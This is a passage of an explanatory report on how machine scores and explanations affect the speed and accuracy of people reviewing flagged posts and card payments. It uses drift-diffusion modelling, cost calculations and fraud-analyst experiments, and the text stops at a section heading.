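# Speed and Accuracy in Human Review of Machine-Flagged Content: What Explanations Change

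## How people review content that a machine has flagged

In human review of machine-flagged content, a person checks items that an automated system has marked as possible rule violations or errors. An item may be a post on a social network, a card payment that looks fraudulent, or a claim in AI-written text that may be false. The mark is called a flag, and the person who decides whether it is right is called a reviewer (a moderator on social platforms, an analyst on fraud teams). The two measures of performance are decision time and accuracy. Decision time is the number of seconds from when the item appears on the screen to when the reviewer decides. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a reference answer, which may itself be open to dispute.

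The reviewer's screen can show a number, a marked phrase, a sentence of reasoning or a quoted source beside the flagged item. Each takes time to read and may make the reviewer more or less likely to reach the right answer.

### From upload to decision

This invented post is the example: "Typical Harrowby. They follow each other round the roundabout like sheep, and nobody else gets home." The platform's policy, also invented, forbids demeaning comparisons of people to animals based on where the people come from.

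Soon after a post is uploaded, a classifier (a model trained to sort items into categories) processes the text and gives it a score that estimates how likely the post is to be a violation. Suppose the platform leaves up posts that score below 0.10 without further checks, removes those above 0.95 at once, and sends everything in between to a queue for human review. A post that scores 0.62 would join the queue. Fraud teams sort payments into similar bands. Real platforms have a wider choice of automatic actions. Dietrich (2024), in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, lists blocking an upload, removing a post and deleting an account, all without human involvement, and describes Facebook and Instagram as hybrid systems in which AI decides some cases alone and passes others to people.

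Posts can reach human reviewers without a middling classifier score. Users report some that the classifier let through. Others should go to a person whatever their score, according to *Strengthening Trust* (Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code of conduct from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. The code would let automated systems flag posts that may be criminal, such as threats of violence, but never make the final decision on them.

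A second model may also check flagged posts before human reviewers see them. Running a large language model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a large platform, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026). Platforms therefore tend to reserve these models for grey-area cases, such as sarcasm or complicated harassment, that smaller and faster models misclassify. A language model might well recognise "like sheep" as an idiom and clear the Harrowby post. If it does not, a person reviews the post.

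The reviewer reads the post, compares it with the written policy and then leaves it up, removes it or escalates it to a more senior reviewer, which takes longer. Commercial reviewers may handle hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each. They do not always agree. In a 2024 case, Meta's automated systems had flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One reviewer found a violation, but another did not. Policy specialists then agreed with the second reviewer, as did the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to rule on difficult moderation decisions. Any accuracy figure for such a case depends on whose decision is treated as correct.

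If the reviewer removes the Harrowby post, its author may appeal, and the platform has to decide again. Kath and colleagues also use language models for appeals, to summarize video transcripts or long comment threads for the reviewer and to draft an explanation of the decision that refers to the policy.

### Why the queue is harder than the stream

A classifier can be very accurate overall and still be unreliable on the items it sends to human reviewers. Suppose it scores 10,000 posts. It gives 9,000 a very low score and is wrong about 1% of them (90 errors), and it gives 500 a very high score and is wrong about 2% of them (10 errors). The remaining 500 get middling scores and go to reviewers, and the classifier's best guess is wrong for 40% of these (200 errors). Its accuracy is 97% across all the posts but 60% on those that people review, which account for two-thirds of its errors.

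The numbers are invented, but the drop follows from how the thresholds select posts. If a classifier's scores are well calibrated, 62 of every 100 posts that score 0.62 are violations, so a machine that proposes "violation" for all of them is right 62 times. For a score *p*, the better of the two possible answers is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which falls to one half as *p* approaches one half. A platform that sends people the posts with middling scores is therefore sending them the posts on which the machine's answer is least likely to be right.

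The base rate, meaning the share of items that break the rules, is also higher in the review queue than among all uploads. If half the queue in this example breaks the rules, then about 8% of all uploads do, so reviewers see a very different mix of posts than users do.

Items also reach the queue by other routes, and how far a reviewer should trust the classifier's output depends partly on the route. When a user reports a post that the classifier scored low, someone has already disputed that score, though people also report posts merely because they dislike them. A threat that policy requires a person to review may have a score of 0.99, and the classifier may be quite dependable in such cases. The overall accuracy figure hides these differences, but the review screen could show how each item arrived.

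Kettemann and colleagues list signs that a case is too complex for automated judgement: irony, regional idiom, religious or cultural symbols whose meaning varies by place, topics that strongly affect marginalised groups, and overlap with elections, protest or war. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) reports, citing earlier research, that the cases left to people are often the most complex and the most distressing. Platforms frequently outsource this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where reviewers do it under precarious conditions.

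A model's wrong answer and its explanation can come from the same mistake. A model that classifies "like sheep" as a slur will probably highlight those two words, and it can produce a fluent sentence about dehumanising language. Over-reliance occurs when reviewers accept a machine's error that they would have avoided alone. Under-reliance occurs when they reject or ignore the machine when it is right. An on-screen notice that the system is "97% accurate" would be true of the stream in the example above, but it would encourage over-reliance in the queue.

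### What the screen can show

Six kinds of help recur in research on review tools. For the Harrowby post they might look like this:

| Aid | On the reviewer's screen |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 |
| Verdict | "Violation" |
| Highlight | The words "like sheep", marked in yellow |
| Structured tags | "Harrowby" marked as *target*; "like sheep" marked as *demeaning comparison* |
| Free-text rationale | "The post compares the residents of a town with animals, which the policy on demeaning comparisons forbids." |
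| Evidence | A local news story about that morning's Harrowby Wool Fair, at which residents in sheep costumes paraded round the roundabout |

The score and the verdict give the reviewer a conclusion without the reasons for it. The score at least indicates the degree of doubt, whereas "violation" looks the same at 0.62 as at 0.99. A highlight shows the reviewer a passage but not why it matters. Structured tags link each passage to a part of the rule, so the reviewer can see when a part is missing. For example, a post with an animal comparison but no target would not break this policy.

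A free-text rationale states the argument in full, and the reviewer has to read it. At an ordinary pace of about four words a second, the seventeen words in the table take about four seconds to read, which is noticeable when the post itself takes about as long. Some papers use "rationale" to mean what this report calls a highlight.

Evidence is the only one of the six aids that comes from outside the post and the policy. In this case it changes the answer because it shows that the author was describing a parade, which marking or tagging the post's words could not have revealed. It is also the slowest aid to use if the reviewer has to open the story and judge whether it is relevant. A designer can combine the aids, or show evidence without the verdict.

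Experiments use two further kinds of explanation that a working system would not deliberately offer. A gold explanation is written or checked by people for the study. It may be better than anything a deployed model would produce, so a benefit found with it is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the benefit in practice. A placebo explanation is random or irrelevant, such as a highlight on the word "roundabout". If reviewers change their behaviour as much with a placebo as with a real explanation, the change is due to the presence of an explanation, not its content.

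### Moderation in late 2026

People do a shrinking share of this work, most visibly at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg reports that these vendors include companies like Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, and that the new tools build on large language models (*Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts were disabled and on reports to law enforcement. Meta reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

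The change then sped up. Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, some of them in the integrity teams that deal with abuse, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a blog post from the digital rights organisation APC. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that AI was already handling 50% of review tasks and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The 90% is a share of tasks, although the article's title presents it as a share of staff. The target also applies only to specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

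By November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian that the company's moderation systems were working badly. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they said that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

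Both accounts may be true. Meta's figure implies that the systems make 87 mistakes for every 100 that human reviewers make, but it is an average, and Meta's statement doesn't break it down by language or type of rule. If the March and November tests are at all comparable, a cut in mistakes of more than 60% in one category and 13% overall leaves plenty of room for categories in which the systems do no better than people, or do worse. Those could easily be the categories that the employees describe. The employees give no error rates, so their account is evidence of where to look for failures but not of how common the failures are. Meta's test compares machines with people, and neither side addresses decisions that a person makes with the machine's output on the screen.

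The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) treats much of this as unsettled. The Board had welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less distressing material for reviewers, but had warned that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In October it asked the public, among other things, how platforms should route and escalate posts to human reviewers. If automation handles the easier posts first, as it does under the thresholds in the example, the remaining reviewers will face a harder mix of posts than reviewers did a few years ago.

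### What the law requires of the people involved

European Union law requires human involvement when platforms handle users' complaints about moderation decisions. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on online services, a platform must send the complainant a reasoned decision without undue delay and point out the option of an out-of-court settlement. The text of the article, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also says the platform must reach that decision "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. This duty does not require a person to take part in the original removal.

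Commentators disagree about how much human work the duty requires. Kettemann and colleagues read it as requiring human review of every appeal. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholarship, argues that staff can supervise the system without examining each complaint, and that human review of every contested decision would be "neither practical nor desirable". On this view, a hurried glance from a badly paid worker does nothing for the user's dignity, and human involvement is worthwhile where it corrects errors and bias or helps users understand a decision. The wording arguably favours this looser reading, since supervising a decision is different from making it, although handling a complaint without any human involvement is hard to reconcile with the ban on purely automated decisions. Under the strict reading, people must review every complaint, so a review tool that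 saves a few seconds on each would quickly save a lot of time. Under the looser reading, they might see only samples and exceptions, and the tool's effect on accuracy would matter more than its effect on speed.

A reviewer who approved whatever the machine proposed would satisfy even the strict reading on paper. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on joint human and machine decisions in content moderation, identifies 14 factors that influence meaningful human involvement and proposes using them to judge both existing and planned arrangements. The review also finds that academic disciplines define the "human in the loop" quite differently, and that the influences on the quality of these joint decisions are still not well enough understood.

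The HIIG code, which Mahlow co-wrote, is a separate document with ten principles, some of which concern the reviewer's interface. Kettemann and colleagues ask for interfaces that reviewers can understand and control and that help prevent errors, blurred previews of distressing images, and a simple button for correcting the system. They also want reviewers to be trained in how the automated systems work. These recommendations come from consultation with platforms, campaign groups and academics, and they are more goals than designs. Whoever builds the tool still has to decide what to show next to the Harrowby post, when the reviewer has only seconds and the machine is wrong about a good part of the queue. To decide, they need to know which of these aids save time, which prevent errors, and whether any do both.

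## How speed trades against accuracy, and how to weigh the two

A reviewer who spends longer on the Harrowby post will usually judge it more accurately but review fewer posts that day. Psychologists have timed people making two-way choices since the late nineteenth century, and many now describe this tradeoff with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence, keeps a running total, and decides once one answer is far enough ahead of the other. The model separates several factors that are combined in raw measures of time and accuracy, which helps when two review tools add the same three seconds to a decision for different reasons.

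### Evidence, noise and caution

Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, traces the idea to a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945 for choosing between two hypotheses from noisy data. The test keeps sampling until the evidence for one hypothesis outweighs the evidence for the other by a set amount. No other procedure reaches the same accuracy with fewer observations on average. Cognitive scientists later applied Wald's test to human choices. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff let the strength of the evidence vary from one trial to the next. The model could then account for people's errors often being slower than their correct answers, which earlier versions had not done.

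For the Harrowby post, the running total starts at zero, midway between "remove" and "leave up". The words "like sheep" move it towards removal. The roundabout moves it back a little, since the author may only be complaining about traffic. Three quantities govern what happens:

- The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence builds towards the right answer. It depends on the post and on the reviewer, so someone who knows the policy well has a higher drift rate on the same post.
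- The noise, *s*, is the moment-to-moment variation in that evidence.
- The bound, *a*, is the lead that one answer needs before the reviewer decides. A cautious reviewer has a high bound. (Many papers use *a* for the whole distance between the two bounds, which is twice the *a* used here.)

For a reviewer who starts midway, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the accuracy and the mean decision time as

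P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. When the evidence is very clear, the mean time is therefore close to *a*/*v*, the distance divided by the speed. Multiplying *v*, *s* and *a* by the same number changes neither result, so researchers usually fix one of them. With *s* = 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these values:

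| Setting | Drift *v* | Bound *a* | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| More caution | 0.5 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 1.91 |
| Clearer evidence | 0.75 | 1 | 81.8% | 0.85 |

More caution and clearer evidence raise accuracy by the same amount here, but caution doubles the time and clearer evidence slightly reduces it. Plotting accuracy against time for every possible bound gives a curve that rises and then flattens. Raising the bound again, from 1.5 to 2, adds only another 6.3 points of accuracy and takes a further 1.14 units of time. More caution moves a reviewer along this curve, while clearer evidence shifts the whole curve, so the reviewer can be more accurate, faster or some of both.

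Behaviour in the laboratory fits this division quite well. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) had volunteers judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. A change in the drift rate alone could explain the effect of making the direction harder to judge, and a change in the bounds alone could explain the effect of telling people to be fast or to be accurate.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports a 2023 experiment in which people had to pick out a hostile ship. Participants who took more steps to gather information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), which fits a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. An automated decision aid eased this tradeoff by reducing the average from 20.0 steps to 15.9 while accuracy rose. Making the aid more transparent had no measurable effect on the number of steps or the accuracy, so the benefit came from the aid's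 advice rather than the extra information about it.

Reviewers take longer on harder posts and make more mistakes on them. At the baseline bound, a drift rate of 0.75 gives 81.8% accuracy in 0.85 units of time, while a drift rate of 0.25, which represents a harder post, gives 62.2% in 0.98. A review team's logs may therefore show that slow decisions are less accurate than quick ones, even though every reviewer would be more accurate if they slowed down.

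Some evidence suggests that moderation decisions follow the same pattern. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 people 15 pairs of invented social media posts each and asked which post was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, which removed the easiest way to tell them apart. The task had no correct answers, so the study could not measure accuracy. Davidson also notes that response time includes reading, attention and hand movement as well as deliberation.

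The model is only an illustration for most review work. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to single-stage choices with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder write in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions* (1998) that when responses take much longer, people have probably made several attempts at the decision. Researchers have occasionally applied the model to tasks that take several seconds, but reading a post, checking the policy and reading the post again is more complicated than the dot task. A reviewer can also escalate, while the model allows only two answers. The model is useful here for separating different effects, but its percentages can't be assumed to hold in a real queue.

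### Four ways an explanation can act

An explanation can raise *v*, the drift rate towards the right answer, by making the evidence clearer. The news story about the Harrowby Wool Fair would do this because it settles a question the post leaves open. A structured tag might do it too, by saving the reviewer the work of matching words to the rule. But a highlight that draws attention to "like sheep" and away from the rest of the post may lower *v*.

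An explanation can also change how careful people are, which changes *a*. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people recruited online to accept or reject advice about whether X-rays showed a broken bone. The advice was right about 65% of the time and was labelled as coming from either an AI or other participants. People responded 90 milliseconds more slowly when they thought it came from an AI. The researchers fitted a relative of the drift-diffusion model to the results and attributed the delay to a higher threshold for deciding. How fast evidence built up and people's initial preferences did not differ between the two sources.

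Despite the extra caution in that experiment, the source of the advice made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with it. A second experiment, which attributed the human advice to expert radiologists, found the same hesitancy towards the AI. Both experiments compared two labels on the same kind of advice. They are evidence that a label can make people more careful, but they don't show what happens when advice is added to a screen that had none.

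An explanation also takes time to read. Ratcliff and McKoon count everything outside the decision itself, such as taking in the stimulus and pressing the key, as separate "nondecision" time, and an added stage of processing lengthens it. Nondecision time is typically 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in laboratory tasks (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022, *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*). Reading the seventeen-word rationale for the Harrowby post would add about four seconds.

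Whether four seconds of reading is a lot depends on what the reviewer gains from the rationale. If one unit of model time stands for ten seconds, the baseline reviewer takes 9.2 seconds and is right 73.1% of the time. This conversion stretches the model well past its proper range but gives familiar magnitudes. If the rationale raises the drift rate from 0.5 to 0.75, it saves 0.8 seconds of deliberation and adds four of reading, so the reviewer takes about 12.5 seconds and is right 81.8% of the time. On a chart of accuracy against time, both a helpful rationale and greater care would appear as slower, more accurate review, but a reviewer would need 19.1 seconds to reach 81.8% through care alone. A placebo explanation that people read and then ignored would add the same four seconds and leave accuracy at 73.1%. A tool that adds time should therefore be compared with unaided reviewers who have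 the same amount of time, as well as with those working at their usual pace.

### Starting closer to the machine's answer

The remaining effect comes mainly from verdicts and scores, though a one-sided rationale can cause it too. A reviewer who sees "violation" before reading the post may start closer to that answer and need less evidence to reach it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) similarly describe an AI recommendation as an anchor from which people adjust. They argue that researchers should judge such help on accuracy and time together.

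Suppose the verdict moves the start by 0.5, half of the way to the machine's answer, with the other settings at baseline. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the error rate for any starting point. If *x* is the distance of the start from the midpoint, counted as positive in the direction of the right answer, then with *s* = 1

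error rate = (exp(−2*vx*) − exp(−2*va*)) / (exp(2*va*) − exp(−2*va*))

When the machine is right, *x* = 0.5 and the error rate is (0.607 − 0.368) / 2.350, or 10.2%, so the reviewer's accuracy is 89.8%. When the machine is wrong, *x* = −0.5 and the error rate is (1.649 − 0.368) / 2.350, or 54.5%, so accuracy falls to 45.5%. The mean decision times are 0.59 and 0.82 respectively, both shorter than the 0.92 from a neutral start. Decisions are faster even when the machine is wrong because the reviewer starts closer to the wrong answer.

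Compared with the neutral start, the reviewer gains 16.7 points of accuracy on items the machine gets right and loses 27.6 on those it gets wrong. The gains outweigh the losses only if the machine is right on more than about 62% of items (27.6 / (16.7 + 27.6)). In the example queue, where the classifier's best guess was right for 60% of items, showing this verdict would lower accuracy from 73.1% to 72.1% and shorten decisions by about a quarter. A manager might well accept that, but the averages hide a great deal of over-reliance. When the machine is wrong, the reviewer who sees this verdict is right less than half the time.

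Leaning towards the machine is not a mistake in itself. Bogacz and colleagues reproduce a 1965 result by Ward Edwards on where a person should start when one answer is more likely than the other. If the machine is right with probability *p*, the best shift towards its answer is

*x* = (*s*²/2*v*) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

For the Harrowby post's score of 0.62, this comes to about 0.5, the shift in the example. At that level of machine accuracy, the shift doesn't change the reviewer's accuracy but cuts the mean time from 0.92 to 0.68. A shift half that size would be slower but would raise accuracy to 74.4%. So if the score is well calibrated, taking it at face value would justify a moderate lean and save time.

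The same formula shows how an on-screen notice of "97% accurate" could do harm. The best shift for *p* = 0.97 is about 3.5, far beyond the bound of 1, so a reviewer who believed the notice would have no reason to read the post. With these settings, this happens once *p* reaches 73.1%, the reviewer's unaided accuracy, because the machine's verdict alone then provides as much certainty as the reviewer requires to decide.

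*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) is more critical of shifted starting points. It argues that effortless AI answers corrupt the starting point, so people decide quickly on very little evidence, and it proposes deliberate friction to return them to neutral. The paper is a research proposal and reports no measurements. The 97% case shows that the worry is reasonable, but a neutral start is best only if the machine's answer is no better than chance. If the machine is right 90% of the time, resetting reviewers to neutral would discard useful information and slow them down.

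A simpler calculation that ignores time gives a useful check on the 62%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats advice-taking as a problem of telling good advice from bad. Let *h* be the person's accuracy and *q* the machine's. When the two disagree, the person switches to the machine's answer at one rate if the machine is right (the hit rate) and at another if it is wrong (the false alarm rate). Advice then helps if

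(1 − *h*) × *q* × hit rate > *h* × (1 − *q*) × false alarm rate

If people can't tell good advice from bad, the advice corrects their errors at the same rate as it spoils their correct answers, and the condition reduces to *q* > *h*, meaning the machine has to be more accurate than the person. With the shifted start, the machine breaks even at 62% accuracy, below the reviewer's 73.1%, because the reviewer still reads the post. The shift corrects about 62% of the errors the reviewer would have made when the machine is right, and spoils about 38% of the correct answers when it is wrong. An explanation that widened the gap between these two rates would make even a mediocre machine worth consulting.

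A verdict might also keep influencing the reviewer throughout the decision. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes work by Strickland and colleagues in which automated advice speeds up or inhibits the build-up of evidence. Asking reviewers to take more care helps only when the verdict shifts their starting point. In that case, raising the bound from 1 to 1.5 increases accuracy on the machine's errors from 45.5% to 66.5%. If a wrong verdict instead biases how the reviewer reads every word and changes the drift rate from 0.5 to −0.1, accuracy is 45.0%, and the same increase in care lowers it to 42.6% because the reviewer spends the extra time collecting misleading evidence.

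The spread of decision times can distinguish a shifted starting point from a bias in the drift rate, but average times will not. Ratcliff and McKoon explain that a shifted starting point substantially changes both the fastest and slowest responses, whereas a bias in the drift rate mostly changes the slowest. A team that logs every decision time already has the data to check for this difference.

### Putting a price on seconds and errors

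A design that is faster and more accurate than its rival needs no further analysis. When one is faster and the other more accurate, someone has to decide what a second is worth and what an error costs. A simple formula for the cost of an item is

cost = wage × time + (chance of a miss × its cost) + (chance of a wrongful removal × its cost)

A miss is a violation that stays up. Since the 1940s, statisticians have used a simpler version of this sum, called Bayes risk, with a single penalty for all errors. Review work needs separate penalties for misses and wrongful removals, because leaving up a threat and deleting a harmless joke do very different damage.

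If the base rate is *b*, the chance of a miss is *b* times the share of violations that reviewers leave up. The chance of a wrongful removal is (1 − *b*) times the share of acceptable posts that they take down. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of violations and remove 30% of acceptable posts with tool A, but miss 30% of violations and remove 10% of acceptable posts with tool B. Suppose also that a miss costs $2, a wrongful removal costs $1, and both tools take the same time.

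| Base rate | Accuracy with A | Error cost per item with A | Accuracy with B | Error cost per item with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | $0.25 | 80% | $0.35 |
| 8% | 71.6% | $0.29 | 88.4% | $0.14 |

These are the base rates of the review queue and of all uploads in the earlier example. In the queue, the tools are equally accurate and A costs less. In a random audit of uploads, B is far more accurate and costs half as much. They cost the same at a base rate of one third. Many experiments show people equal numbers of violations and acceptable posts for convenience, so their results can lead a platform with a different mix to choose the wrong tool.

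Few platforms could put a dollar figure on the harm a wrongful removal does to them, let alone to the user. It is often easier to calculate how much harm an error would have to do to justify slower review. In a hypothetical example, reviewers using one design take 12 seconds per item and are right 80% of the time, while reviewers using another take 15 seconds and are right 85% of the time. The slower design takes three more seconds per item and yields 0.05 more correct decisions per item, which works out to 60 seconds per extra correct decision. At $18 an hour, those 60 seconds cost $0.30, so the slower design is worth using if the average error does more than 30 cents' worth of harm.

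In the ten-second version of the model, the helpful rationale takes about 37 seconds per extra correct decision, and extra care alone takes about 113 seconds. Fraud researchers have a different measure, Percent Dollar Regret, which weights decisions by the money at stake.

Edwards's analysis also limits how long deliberation is worthwhile. For someone who sets the bound to minimise Bayes risk, the mean decision time never exceeds 0.136 times the cost of an error, with that cost expressed in time. At $18 an hour, an error that costs $1 is worth 200 seconds, so the limit is about 27 seconds. The mean reaches this limit on items of middling difficulty, on which the reviewer would still be wrong about 13.5% of the time. Easy items need less time because the evidence is clear. Hopeless items also deserve less, because an immediate guess is as good as a later one. A platform would presumably rather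 have reviewers escalate a hopeless post than guess, but they should still decide to do so early. The longer times in Davidson's experiment suggest that people tend to spend more time on hopeless items instead.

### When the shift is fixed

The price of 30 cents applies only if the platform can buy more reviewer time whenever it needs it. Often it can't, at least not on the same day. In an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds, a reviewer with the 12-second design decides 2,400 items and gets 1,920 of them right. With the 15-second design, the reviewer decides 1,920 items and gets 1,632 right. The more accurate design produces 288 fewer correct decisions and leaves 480 more items unreviewed.

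The 480 unreviewed items still stay up, stay down, or follow the classifier's best guess by default. If that default is right for a share *d* of them, the slower design makes more correct decisions only when 1,632 + 480*d* is greater than 1,920, so *d* must exceed 60%. In the example queue, the classifier's best guess is right for exactly 60% of items, so the two designs tie. If the default is to leave everything up and half the queue breaks the rules, *d* is 50% and the faster design makes 48 more correct decisions. A platform that can choose which items go unreviewed will get a higher *d* than either figure by choosing those on which the classifier is most reliable.

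Extra reviewer time can go to slower decisions or to more items. Slowing down yields one extra correct decision for every 60 seconds. Reviewing one more item at the faster pace takes 12 seconds and raises the chance of a correct outcome from *d*, the default's accuracy, to 0.80, so it yields one extra correct outcome for every 12 / (0.80 − *d*) seconds. That is 40 seconds when the default is right half the time and 120 seconds when it is right 70% of the time. A platform with a poor default should therefore use the time to cover more of the queue, while one with a good default can let reviewers take longer on fewer posts.

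If the platform can pay for overtime, reviewers can clear the 480 items at 15 seconds each in two hours, for $36. The total rises to 2,040 correct decisions, 120 more than the faster design delivers. Each additional correct decision then costs 30 cents, the same as before.

In all of these calculations, the design determines the reviewer's pace. In practice, reviewers choose much of it themselves, and they don't always choose the pace that gets the most decisions right per hour. Bogacz and colleagues discuss repeated findings that people are slower and more accurate than would maximise their rewards. People may simply dislike being wrong. Their caution may also be a sensible hedge, because in the model a bound that is slightly too high reduces rewards less than one that is too low by the same amount.

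People can learn to balance speed and accuracy better. In a 1989 experiment that Bogacz and colleagues describe, participants who had to minimise a stated penalty for time and errors came close to the best balance, but only after hundreds of trials with feedback on each. A moderator who hears about a mistake only when a user appeals has much less to learn from, and a quota of items per hour gives feedback only on speed.

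## Whether to show the machine's score

A score is the easiest aid to add to a review screen. The system has already calculated it by the time an item joins the queue, and a reviewer can read it in about a second. Two experiments measured how a score affects decisions on online card payments. Both used the same three professional fraud analysts and payments from the same online retailer. The analysts decided faster with the score in both experiments, but their accuracy fell in the first and rose in the second.

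### Faster decisions, more mistakes

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts past payments whose outcome the retailer already knew. All had middling fraud scores, which the retailer's system leaves to people to review. The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone (addresses, email, purchase history), then 200 with the fraud score added, then 300 for each of three kinds of explanation.

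The explanations were feature attributions, meaning lists of the details, or features, that moved the score most. Each list had six entries, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. The three methods explain the same model, a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees:

- LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the payment, records how the score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.
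- SHAP compares the score with and without a feature, across combinations of the other features, and credits the feature with its average effect.
- TreeInterpreter follows the payment down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the estimate at the branches that test it.

| Screen | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments refused | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
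| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Seeing the score cut the analysts' average time by a quarter, but their accuracy fell to about what they would have achieved by guessing, since the researchers had chosen a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. An unreliable score would produce this pattern if it shifted the analysts' starting point. The fall in accuracy had a *p*-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 90% level that Jesus and colleagues set in advance but not at the more usual 95%. Explanations appeared to recover some of the lost accuracy, though none of those gains over the score alone was significant.

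### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, first released in 2022. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as it did in the retailer's real queue, and the analysts could escalate a payment instead of deciding on it. Each screen had 500 payments. Two of the screens showed placebo explanations: one listed features picked at random, and the other listed useless features, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp.

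| Screen | Accuracy | Percent Dollar Regret | Escalated | Mean time | Time on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5 | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 43.8 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9 | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38.1 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7 | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48.1 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0 | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 48.8 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6 | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42.1 s |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0 | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49.1 s |
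| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7 | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 52.6 s |

The last column is the mean time without a charge that the researchers added for each escalation.

Accuracy is a poor guide to success in this queue. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every payment without looking would be right 85% of the time, which is better than any row of the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore judged decisions mainly by Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. If *R* is the total value of the legitimate sales that analysts refused, *A* the total value of the frauds they approved, and *L* the value of all the legitimate sales, then

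PDR = ((*β* + *δλ*) × *R* + *α* × *A*) / ((1 + *λ*) × *L*)

Here *λ* is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of the current sale, and the researchers set it to 3. A refused customer gives up on the purchase with probability *β* = 0.5 and leaves the retailer for good with probability *δ* = 0.1. The cost of an approved fraud is *α* = 3 times the sale, to cover the refund, the lost goods, card-processor penalties and the further fraud that lax checks attract. (The paper writes *α* as −3 because it is a loss.)

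Wrongly refusing a $100 sale therefore costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80, and wrongly approving one costs $300. To minimise the expected loss, an analyst would refuse a sale once the chance of fraud passed 80 / (80 + 300), or 21%. Approving everything would produce a PDR of about 13% if frauds and legitimate sales had the same average value, so the analysts did better on this measure than if they had approved every sale.

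A raw score can also mislead analysts who apply the 21% threshold. The retailer's model gives scores from 0 to 1,000, and most of the payments that go to analysts score between 500 and 617. Anyone who read 560 as a 56% chance of fraud would refuse every payment in the queue, although only 15% are fraudulent. Experienced analysts presumably know that the score isn't a probability, but a new one may not, and a calibrated percentage would avoid the problem.

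Adding the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (*p* = 0.03) but made no significant difference to PDR. The analysts refused 12.0% of legitimate sales instead of 18.7%, but they still caught about 49% of frauds. A missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrongful refusal, so most of the money at stake was in missed frauds, which the score did not reduce.

### Where the saved seconds came from

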